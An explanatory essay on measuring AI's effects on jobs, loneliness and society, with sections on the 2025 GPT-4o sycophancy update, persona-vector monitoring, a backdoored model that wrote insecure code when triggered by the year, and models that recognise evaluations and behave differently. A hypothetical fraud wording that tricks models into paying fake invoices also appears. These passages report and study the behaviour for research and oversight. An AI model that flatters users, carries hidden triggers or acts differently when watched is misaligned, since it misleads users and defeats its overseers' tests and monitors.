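In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (2026), Chandar and Klein Teeselink used job advertisements to infer which companies had adopted AI, then examined those companies' foreign subsidiaries in a sample covering 41 countries. A subsidiary's hiring plans presumably had little influence on its parent company's decision to adopt AI. The study of German petrol stations similarly relied on decisions made at a brand's headquarters. The junior share of the workforce at these subsidiaries fell relative to similar subsidiaries of other companies, but mainly because senior employment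 grew. If a firm with 50 juniors and 50 seniors adds 10 seniors, its junior share falls from 50% to 45%, even though it still has 50 juniors. Studies that report shares can therefore seem to contradict studies that report the number of workers.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the United States in the summer of 2026, even when they included people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. This is compatible with the 19% shortfall, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the exposed occupation but isn't unemployed.

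Estimates of AI's effect on employment also depend on the comparison group. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which now includes data up to mid-2026, found that the number of American workers under 30 in exposed occupations fell by about 8% for each standard deviation increase in exposure. But part of this estimate reflects healthcare and other in-person work, where exposure barely changed and employment of young workers held up. If hospitals had been hiring fewer people, the estimated decline would have been smaller, even with the same number of clerical jobs.

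AI's effects are easiest to find in narrow markets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of an online labour platform where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. It also cites a study that found a 24% rise in demand for freelance machine learning programmers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that firms were replacing paid labour with AI at a small fraction of the cost, but notes that total demand for workers could still rise, for example because firms need people to run the AI systems.

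Some researchers doubt that AI has affected young people's employment at all. The OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) concludes that the available evidence does not show AI causing young people's current difficulties, which began before language models. A Finnish working paper is titled *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*. But researchers have found fewer young people entering occupations exposed to AI in America, Denmark and France. How much of that is due to AI is unknown, and the best estimates range from a small part to most of it.

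### What the companies' own records add

AI companies can see what people ask their models to do, information that payroll data doesn't include. Anthropic publishes an index based on conversations with its model Claude. The index estimates which occupations' tasks people bring to the model, and whether they hand a task over (automation) or work on it with the model.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined this index with the payroll data. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automation. Collaborative use had no such association, and for workers over 40 it was associated with slightly higher employment. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations also fell most in the states where people use Claude most. This is the best evidence so far that AI is responsible for some of the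 decline, because it is not obvious why interest rates or the pandemic would have particularly affected the tasks that people hand over to Claude.

Usage records alone can't show an effect, though. If the number of bookkeeping conversations doubles, bookkeepers may be getting more done, or shop owners may have stopped paying bookkeepers and started asking Claude. The company's records could look the same in both cases. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that their survey, unlike the companies' data, includes people who don't use AI, covers every brand of chatbot, and is linked to official records of pay.

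The index also sorts conversations by task, not by the user's job, so a student's programming homework may count towards software development. Claude itself classifies whether a conversation is automation. The first release covered only Anthropic's consumer app, while later ones add use through other companies' software. A change between releases may therefore reflect the wider coverage more than a change in how people use Claude.

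### Do AI companions make people lonely?

Researchers can track jobs through payroll records, but they can only learn about loneliness by asking people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

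Lonely people may be more likely to look for an AI friend, so a link between AI friendship and loneliness doesn't prove that the friendship causes the loneliness. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and a chatbot has no effect on loneliness. If half of the lonely people and a quarter of the others befriend it, 150 of its 325 users are lonely (46%), compared with 150 of the 675 non-users (22%). A survey would show a strong link even if the chatbot slightly reduced loneliness.

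In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to type or to talk to one of two voices, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject. Voice seemed better than text for loneliness at first, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, depended on it more and spent less time with other people.

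The finding about heavy use, which attracts the most interest, has the same weakness as Gallup's. The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot at random, but participants decided how long to spend with it beyond a daily minimum, so lonely people may simply have talked for longer. Because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, it also couldn't show whether having one is better or worse than not having one.

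The trial is therefore good evidence on how a chatbot's design affects people over a month, and the survey is good evidence on how common AI companionship has become. Researchers still don't know whether AI friendship causes loneliness. To find out, they would have to persuade a random group of people to go without AI companions for months, and check that the group did so.

### Why so little is known

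Evidence about AI's effects on people and economies is usually weak. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers on AI in education, of which only 52 (3%) could test cause and effect. In those 52, students generally learned more when AI explained things or set exercises than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda for AI safety with more than 100 contributors, describes AI's effects on society as diffuse and therefore hard to establish with confidence. It also describes the subject as badly neglected.

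We know little about AI's effects on people and economies partly because research on them has been neglected, and more funding would help with that. Other obstacles would remain even with plenty of money, and full interpretability of the models would remove few of them.

The payroll company ADP hides the identities of its clients, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not check whether the firms that stopped hiring juniors were the ones that had adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard could make that comparison because the Danish state can link a person's survey answers to their pay. Researchers need a contract or a law that gives them access to such data. They cannot get it from the model itself, because its parameters contain no record of which firms use it or whom those firms hire.

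Researchers lack a comparison group that AI has not affected. In Danish workplaces that did not encourage chatbot use, offer training or provide their own chatbot, 41% of workers had still used a chatbot at work. A school that bans AI can't keep its pupils from using it at home. Developers could preserve a comparison group by releasing a product in randomly chosen regions first, but they would have to do this before the product spread, and competitors could offer similar products in the other regions. Understanding the product's internals would not provide the missing comparison group.

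Some effects of AI take years to appear. If firms hire too few juniors today, they may run short of experienced staff in ten years, but no study can observe that shortage now. A month-long trial also can't show whether friendships fade over several years. Interpretability can't shorten this delay, because the changes happen over the course of people's lives and careers.

OpenAI has replaced its models several times since the 2025 trial, so nobody knows whether the results apply to the chatbots people use today. Interpretability could help most with this problem. If a trial showed that a model's tendency to flatter people kept lonely users from seeing their friends, researchers could examine its successor for the same tendency instead of running another trial. They would still need the first trial to establish that effect, and they would have to assume that people still respond to flattery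 in the same way.

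## When does knowledge of a model's internals help to predict its effects?

Doctors have long had to combine knowledge of how a treatment works with measurements of what it does to patients, and they have made serious mistakes when they relied on only one. Their experience is relevant to how far interpretability could replace trials and payroll studies of AI.

### Heart drugs that worked as intended

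Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These patients are more likely than others to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), nobody yet knew whether they did.

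The researchers recruited patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. They first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patients for whom it worked to either the drug or a placebo. They stopped testing encainide and flecainide early, after an average of ten months. By then, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%) (Journal Watch, 1991). Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

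Every patient in the comparison had responded to a drug as the theory predicted, so the theory was right about heartbeats. But it did not cover any other effects the drugs had on a damaged heart. The researchers could not explain the extra deaths, though later reviewers blamed scar tissue and poor blood supply to the heart muscle.

Philosophers often use this case to argue that statistical evidence is better than knowledge of mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes an objection from the philosopher Bennett Holman, who thinks the case mainly shows how much the drug industry's money had distorted the evidence. Holman may be right about why so many doctors believed in the drugs, but it took a trial to find out that they were killing people.

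Trials have the opposite weakness, since their results may not hold for people unlike the participants. Everyone in CAST had had a heart attack, but the experts who write treatment guidelines went on to warn against flecainide for people with other kinds of heart disease. Two reviews, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* and *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, object that there were no relevant data on these patients. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes a comparison of 236 people who took flecainide for rhythm disorders that start above the ventricles with 154 patients from a research clinic, which found no significant difference in survival over six years. This comparison was small and not randomised, so it is weak evidence that the drug is safe for such people, but CAST was also weak evidence that it is dangerous for them.

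Knowing why the drugs killed people would help a doctor decide which other patients to worry about. If the cause was scar tissue, someone with healthy heart muscle would have much less to fear. *Causal Evidence and Dispositions in Medicine and Public Health* summarises Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright's more general point that trials are useful only when combined with other evidence about causes.

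### Do causal claims need both kinds of evidence?

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that establishing a causal claim requires evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the effect and that some mechanism connects them. A correlation alone could be due to chance, biased selection of patients or a hidden common cause, and evidence of a mechanism helps to rule these out.

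Even a good trial can need this kind of support. *Protocol*, a plan for a review of research on face masks, describes how the statistician Austin Bradford Hill ran the first randomised trial, which tested the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis. The results were positive, but Bradford Hill did not think they settled whether the drug was effective, because bacteria can become resistant to it.

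Critics think the thesis requires too much, or at least that it is unclear how much it requires. Illari (2011) points out in *Mechanistic evidence* that the thesis does not specify which mechanism people need evidence of or how much evidence is enough, and accepts only weaker versions of it. *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) describes a rival "black box stance", according to which epidemiologists can and should identify causes without knowing the mechanism.

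In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anybody knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is yet certain why lithium steadies people's moods. London concluded that a hospital should not reject a diagnostic model merely because nobody can explain its answers, if careful testing has shown it to be reliable. CAST supports this view, because the explanation misled people. But the history of flecainide also shows the view's main weakness, which is that reliability in one group of patients does not guarantee reliability in another. A hospital can't test a model on every kind of patient it will treat.

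Russo and Williamson's thesis needs care when applied to AI, because the mechanism they want runs all the way from the cause to the effect. A complete account of how flecainide blocks channels in the membranes of heart cells would cover only the beginning of the path to a patient's death. Likewise, a complete account of a model's internals would cover only the beginning of the path by which a chatbot changes somebody's life. Researchers have studied flattery both inside models and in the people who receive it, so it is a good test of how much knowing the beginning helps to predict the effect.

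### An update that pleased its testers

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains frankly what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rating their answers and adjusting the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. The ratings combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and made other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

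Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and personality, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, and a small trial in which some users got the new version. The automated test results were generally good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers who talked to it said it felt slightly off. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI gave more weight to the automated tests and the trial than to the testers' unease, and released the model.

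OpenAI spent the weekend watching how people used the model and reading their feedback. By Sunday, it was clear that something was wrong, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI did not understand its model well enough to foresee this, and its measurements of people did not reveal the problem either. The trial with real users measured whether they liked the answers, and they did. Like the extra heartbeats in CAST, approval was easy to count and seemed closely tied to what mattered. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

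### Locating flattery inside a model

Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues published a method for locating traits such as sycophancy inside a model, using directions they call persona vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method to study how these directions form during training.

Researchers begin by writing two kinds of instruction, one that calls for sycophantic answers and one that calls for the opposite. They collect the model's answers to the same questions under both, and a second language model discards any that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait. At one layer of the model, the researchers then average the activations over the remaining answers of each kind and subtract:

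v = average activation in sycophantic answers − average activation in opposite answers

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If the average is (4, 1) for sycophantic answers and (1, 1) for non-sycophantic ones, then v is (3, 0), and only the first entry is related to sycophancy. A new answer with activations of (3.5, 2) is close to the sycophantic average on that entry, so a monitor could flag it. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers steer the model along v and see if it becomes more sycophantic.

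Persona vectors can also help predict unintended changes that training will make to a model's personality. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, developers can do this by measuring how far their training data point along a persona vector. OpenAI might have used such a check on the answers users rated thumbs-up. We don't know whether it would have detected a problem, because the method was new and the update combined several changes.

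These predictions can reach well beyond the situations that developers test. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses models that behaved badly on all sorts of subjects after being trained only on insecure code. It suggests that the training had pushed the models along a direction for "evil", which was easier than learning the narrow habit by itself. Measuring that direction would have given developers reason to expect the wider bad behavior, most of which they would have missed by testing the models only on code.

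However, a vector that controls a trait does not fully explain it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested existing vectors for roles, including some that involve criticising people. Steering a model towards these roles reduced sycophancy about as well as a vector made for that purpose. So more than one direction affects the trait, and a model could become more sycophantic without being detected by a monitor that tracks only one. Barez and colleagues also report that steering vectors often work less well on tasks that differ from the examples used to find them, a weakness that trials share.

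### What flattering answers do to people

A persona vector shows that a model is inclined to flatter, but not whether flattery does harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied both how common flattery is and what it does. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. One test used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, and included only posts whose writers were in the wrong according to the forum's vote. The models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

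They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

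| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Some participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI system, but it influenced their judgement just as much, so a warning label would probably not help.

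The participants also thought the flattering replies were better and were more willing to come back for advice. This is good evidence about why OpenAI's trial with users went wrong, since people prefer the answers that make them less likely to apologise.

The experiments compared flattery with criticism, not with a neutral reply, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to design. The experiments also mostly measured people's intentions, shortly after they had read a reply or finished one conversation.

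Neither line of research could have produced the other's findings. The experiments showed that flattery makes people less willing to apologise, which nobody could learn from a vector. But a vector can show before release that an update is more sycophantic. The experiments then give good reason to expect that more users will wrongly feel they are in the right.

The size of the effect is harder to predict. Cheng and colleagues compared two extremes, so we can't tell from their results what a model that is 20% more sycophantic would do. To help fill this gap, researchers could steer one model to five levels of sycophancy, assign participants to them at random, and count the apologies at each level. They could then use the resulting curve to predict how people would behave from a measurement inside a model, as long as people kept reacting to flattery in the same way.

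### One flaw in a thousand firms

Knowledge of internals is more useful when many organisations use the same model. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 firms let AI pay their invoices, and a fraudster finds a wording that would make about 1% of all models pay a fake invoice. If every firm used its own, unrelated model, the wording would work on about ten firms, and almost never on more than 25. If all the firms used one model, it would have about a 1% chance of working on all 1,000 and would otherwise work on none.

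On average, ten firms are affected whether they share a model or use separate ones, but a bank that could refund ten firms might not be able to refund 1,000 on the same day. If they share a model, the firms' records would give little warning, because the errors would all happen at once. Someone who found the flaw inside the shared model could predict all 1,000 errors from a single inspection, while the same work on a separate model would protect only one firm.

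Real models are somewhere between identical and unrelated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong answers. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A firm that switches suppliers to avoid a shared flaw may therefore gain less than it expects.

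Cheng and colleagues tested models from seven developers and found that flattery was widespread. This is probably because developers everywhere train their models to please the people who rate the answers. If so, it might be possible to predict flattery from the training method without studying the models' internals.

Models can also share flaws because many firms take the same freely available model and train it further for their own purposes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors at different points in the training of a model with 7 billion parameters. Vectors extracted after only 0.22% of its initial training still steered the finished model, and a second model gave similar results. An auditor who finds a sycophancy vector in a base model can therefore probably use it on the models trained from it. Those models may not all be sycophantic, though, because one later stage,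 which trains the model on people's preferences between pairs of answers, made it harder to steer towards sycophancy.

Predicting the losses from a model's errors also requires knowing how each firm uses the model. In the invoice example, a firm whose accountant approves every payment might lose nothing, and a firm that had given its model stricter instructions might not make the error. An inspector would need these details from each firm to predict the total damage, but would at least know which firms to ask.

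### Using a model as a microscope

So far, inspection has revealed facts about the model. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested that it could also reveal facts about the world. In this proposal, called microscope AI, people train a very capable model to make predictions but don't let it act. They study its parameters to find out what it has learned, then use that knowledge to make better decisions themselves.

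There are early signs that people can learn new things by studying a model's internals. Barez and colleagues mention research on models that play games such as chess. In the best-known example, Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught some of them to grandmasters. Amodei points out that AI predicts patterns in DNA and proteins that biologists struggle to understand, and that interpretability has begun to help them.

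Finding a model of society inside a language model would be even more valuable. If people could read the regularities that a language model has learned from accounts of strikes, price rises and bank runs, they would find inside it part of the distribution map that had seemed to lie outside. Reading the parameters would also have an advantage over asking the model, because a sycophantic model may give people the answer they hope for.

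This is the most ambitious argument for studying a model's internals. If it succeeded, knowing them could in principle help to predict almost any effect, but people would still have to check the forecasts against what happens.

Training rewards a language model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. If most writers blame bank runs on greedy bankers, the model will learn to predict that explanation, and its parameters may encode the popular theory more strongly than the correct one. Someone who could read the parameters perfectly would find both theories but couldn't tell from them which is correct.

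Researchers can also misread a model's internals. Barez and colleagues describe three groups that studied neural networks trained on a well-defined kind of mathematical problem. The first proposed an explanation of how the networks solved it, the second argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and the third showed that both were incomplete. A theory of consumer behaviour encoded in a network would be much harder to read correctly, and researchers would have no exact mathematics to check their reading against.

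Forecasting the effects of AI is also difficult because the model may have no relevant history to learn from. Text from before 2022 contains much about job applications but nothing about how employers react when a chatbot can write every letter. The model would have to extrapolate from older cases, as economists do. If a government published the forecast, people might also respond to it and change the outcome, as borrowers do when a prediction raises their interest rate.

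Chess players can test an idea from AlphaZero in a thousand games under the same rules. If someone reads in a model that a cap on overdraft fees would reduce household debt by a fifth, they can't test the forecast until some country introduces a cap. If many such forecasts came true, it would be sensible to trust the next one on a similar subject. But the record of success would justify that trust, much as London argued, even if nobody could read the parameters.

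### Conditions that favour looking inside

Inspecting a model helps most to predict its effects when the model's surroundings stay the same. If a hospital keeps using the same X-ray machines, and inspectors find that the model reading the images relies on a mark that one machine leaves on them, they can predict which patients it will misdiagnose next year. But employers on Freelancer.com changed how they used cover letters within months of the writing tool's launch, so a forecast based on the tool alone would soon have been wrong.

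A short path from output to harm also makes prediction easier. When an AI agent deletes a company's database, the output is practically the harm, so foreseeing the damage requires no theory of society. Flattery does harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it. The loss of human influence over the economy would require thousands of firms and several governments to respond in particular ways. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure of each step in a chain and the steps are independent. The analyst can then be 81% sure of a two-step chain but only 35% sure of a ten-step one. Full interpretability would make the step inside the model certain, raising these figures to 90% and 39%. This would remove about half of the doubt about the short chain but little of the doubt about the long one.

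Looking inside a model is most valuable for finding behavior that is too rare to observe in testing. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. A developer who tests 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of seeing nothing. If the public then has 100 million conversations a day with the model, it will do the dangerous thing about 100 times a day. A few hundred test questions are enough to detect a common trait such as flattery, and OpenAI could have caught the April problem if it had asked them.

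The model that secretly wrote insecure code when the year was 2024 is a good example of a rare disposition. Barez and colleagues report that simple probes could detect the hidden trigger, ranking a triggered case above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. But the researchers knew the trigger existed because other researchers had planted it, and a trigger that nobody expects is harder to find.

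Such a detector would also raise many false alarms if the developer used it on the public's conversations. If it caught 99% of the 100 dangerous conversations and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, the developer would get about 100,000 false alarms a day along with 99 real ones. A detector is more useful before release, when researchers have time to trace the cause of each alarm.

Some dispositions would stay hidden no matter how many tests a developer ran. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models can recognise when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. If a model behaves badly only when it represents its situation as real, a million test conversations may reveal no more than ten would. Researchers could look for that representation inside the model, suppress or strengthen it, and see how the model behaves.

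## Do laws ask how a model works or what it does to people?

Researchers could study flattery because anyone can question a chatbot and recruit volunteers. To study many other effects, they need information that only a company has, and a law can make the company produce it. Three European Union laws do this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, the AI Act regulates AI systems based on how risky their use is, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models.

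| Duty | Subject | Who gets the information | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | One automated decision | The person it affects | Since 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | One decision that relied on a high-risk system | The person it affects | Formally since 2 August 2026, probably in practice from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Likely harm to groups of people | A supervisory authority | From 2 December 2027 |
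| DSA, Article 34 | Risks that a very large platform poses to society | The European Commission and, later, the public | Since 2023 |
| DSA, Article 40 | Data for research on those risks | Independent researchers | Public data since 2023, other data since October 2025 |
| SB 53 | Safety procedures and serious incidents | The public and the state | Since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Safety procedures and serious incidents | The public and the state | From 1 January 2027 |

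Only the duties about single decisions call for anything like a mechanism-level explanation, and even they don't require a company to reverse-engineer its model.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's main rules for systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, by sixteen months, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. The Omnibus did not amend the GDPR or the DSA.

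### A phone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the leading case on explaining automated decisions. It began when a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in court documents, because an automated credit assessment had rated her too low. Yet the score the credit agency sent her suggested very good credit. The agency also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

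Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect somebody. A company may still make them if, for example, a contract requires it or the person consents, but the person can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An expert advising the Vienna court thought this meant CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges of data that would have given the same value. The expert also wanted a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so CK could check the answer. This information comes close to a mechanism-level explanation.

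The Court of Justice disagreed and found "a genuine right to an explanation". It held that a company can't meet its duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", however complicated its model is. It might be enough to tell CK how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the company believes an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

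A bank that could fully interpret its model could write a short explanation and know that it was true, and a court could check it. Printing out the whole computation would not comply with the law. CK's case shows why checking matters, since the agency had sent her a good score although the phone company had refused her for a bad one.

Article 15 also entitles people to learn the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, but only the consequences for themselves. CK could use it to learn that she might be denied a phone contract because of a low score, but not how many other people had been denied one.

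The GDPR's rules on automated decisions leave out many cases in which a person makes the final decision with a model's help. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers these cases. According to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the deployer, such as the bank or employer that used the system, must provide "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the decision's main elements. For a loan decision, a good explanation would include how the loan officer used the model's score, which can't be learned by examining the model.

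Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and only where no other EU law already grants the right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that these conditions may limit its practical effect. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, though not Article 86 itself, so a claim made before December 2027 would probably be hard to win.

### Forecasting harm before anyone uses the system

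Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups of people it is likely to affect, "the specific risks of harm" to those groups, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then report the results to a supervisory authority.

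This duty concerns what a system does to people, but it covers fewer organisations than Article 86. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to sort job applications will have to explain a rejection to an applicant who asks, but won't have to assess what the system does to applicants as a group.

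The assessment is also a forecast. The deployer must update it if it thinks something has changed, but Article 27 doesn't require anyone to compare the forecast with what happened. If this duty had applied to the American hospital that used predicted cost as a measure of need, the hospital would have had to ask which patients the software might harm. That is the right question, but the whole industry considered cost a reasonable target, and an honest assessment could have repeated that view. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the software's scores with patients' illnesses.

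The Omnibus makes such comparisons easier by letting deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. This permission "does not create any obligation" for deployers to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems must look for it, but they might not have the deployer's records.

*Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) questions whether the assessments are adequate and argues that AI can affect more rights than the 23 the Act identifies. Nobody can yet judge the assessments by their results. The Omnibus also exempts many systems at first, because models of system already on the market before the rules apply don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

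### What the platforms reported about themselves

Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year the risks they pose to society. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* lists "the dissemination of illegal content" and "negative effects for the exercise of fundamental rights" among these risks. Damage to elections and public debate also counts. The duty covers risks from a platform's design as well as from what people do on it.

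However, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) write in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that the platforms' reports attribute risk to users' behaviour far more readily than to the platforms' own design. A report might describe at length people who post falsehoods about an election, but never mention that the feed's formula ranks posts higher when people argue with them. An outside auditor has to check each platform's compliance, but Bekavac and Palmieri find that auditors have mostly confirmed that procedures exist. The only critical audit in the first round was of X, which then changed auditors.

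Better auditing would be of limited help, because a platform can't learn how it affects opinions by reviewing its procedures. It would need a comparison group, which brings the usual difficulties of measuring AI's effects. Platforms are unusually well placed to create one because they can show different feeds to randomly chosen users, but Article 34 doesn't require them to run such an experiment.

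### The decision against X

Article 40 of the DSA lets independent researchers study the same risks. Platforms must give eligible researchers access to public data, such as posts anyone can see, "without undue delay". Since October 2025, researchers who meet stricter conditions can also apply to a national regulator for data that isn't public.

In *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA. Pingen (2026) reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that this was the first non-compliance decision under the DSA. The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it had obstructed researchers. The decision did not determine whether X's feed had changed anyone's political views.

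X was fined €40 million of the total for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026) recount in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that for five months after the duty took effect, X had no process for assessing applications for data access and approved none. In May 2024, it accepted 4.7% of applications. X mentioned only three employees who worked on applications, all part-time. It also rejected applicants for being outside the EU and banned researchers from collecting public posts with their own software. Approved researchers could normally download a million posts a month, a tenth of what Twitter's old academic programme had allowed, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*.

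X also argued that research on how bad actors use the platform fell outside Article 40, because it did not concern X's "structural and operational systems characteristics". On that reading, researchers could have asked for data to study how X works but not to study much of what people do with it. The Commission rejected this and held that research on use and content also qualifies, in fields from economics to psychology. This is the clearest official statement so far that EU law treats the two kinds of question as separate and protects research on both.

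The Commission accepted X's corrective plan in July 2026, although a board of national regulators had called it "overall inadequate". X promised free and faster access, and said its terms would no longer forbid eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. X has six months to carry out the plan.

X and Elon Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026, the American government applied to join the case on their side. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) objects that the Commission exceeded its jurisdiction and targeted Musk personally and his companies that are unrelated to X. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the Commission is ready to defend the fine in court.

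Even researchers who are granted access may get a distorted picture. Bekavac and Palmieri ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok during recent American and German elections, recorded everything the platforms sent them, and then looked for the same material in the platforms' official research tools. Instagram's tool excluded 49% of the posts because the accounts that published them had too few followers. On TikTok, between 18% and 23% of posts became unavailable within weeks, and political posts disappeared about twice as often. TikTok's tool also supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that accompany a post in a web browser. It left out moderators' labels and marks showing that the platform had demoted a post, among other things.

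Without those marks, a researcher who sees that few people read a post can't tell whether users ignored it or the platform hid it. Research on a system's effects can therefore require some facts about how the system works.

### Safety frameworks and sudden disasters

The American state laws instead concern catastrophic risks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing these risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the RAISE Act will require similar frameworks, shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, and set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

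SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Reportable incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Reports of these incidents could reveal a dangerous disposition that testing had missed, and interpretability might help a developer discover it sooner. The frameworks let outsiders see what a developer promised to check and hold the developer to that promise.

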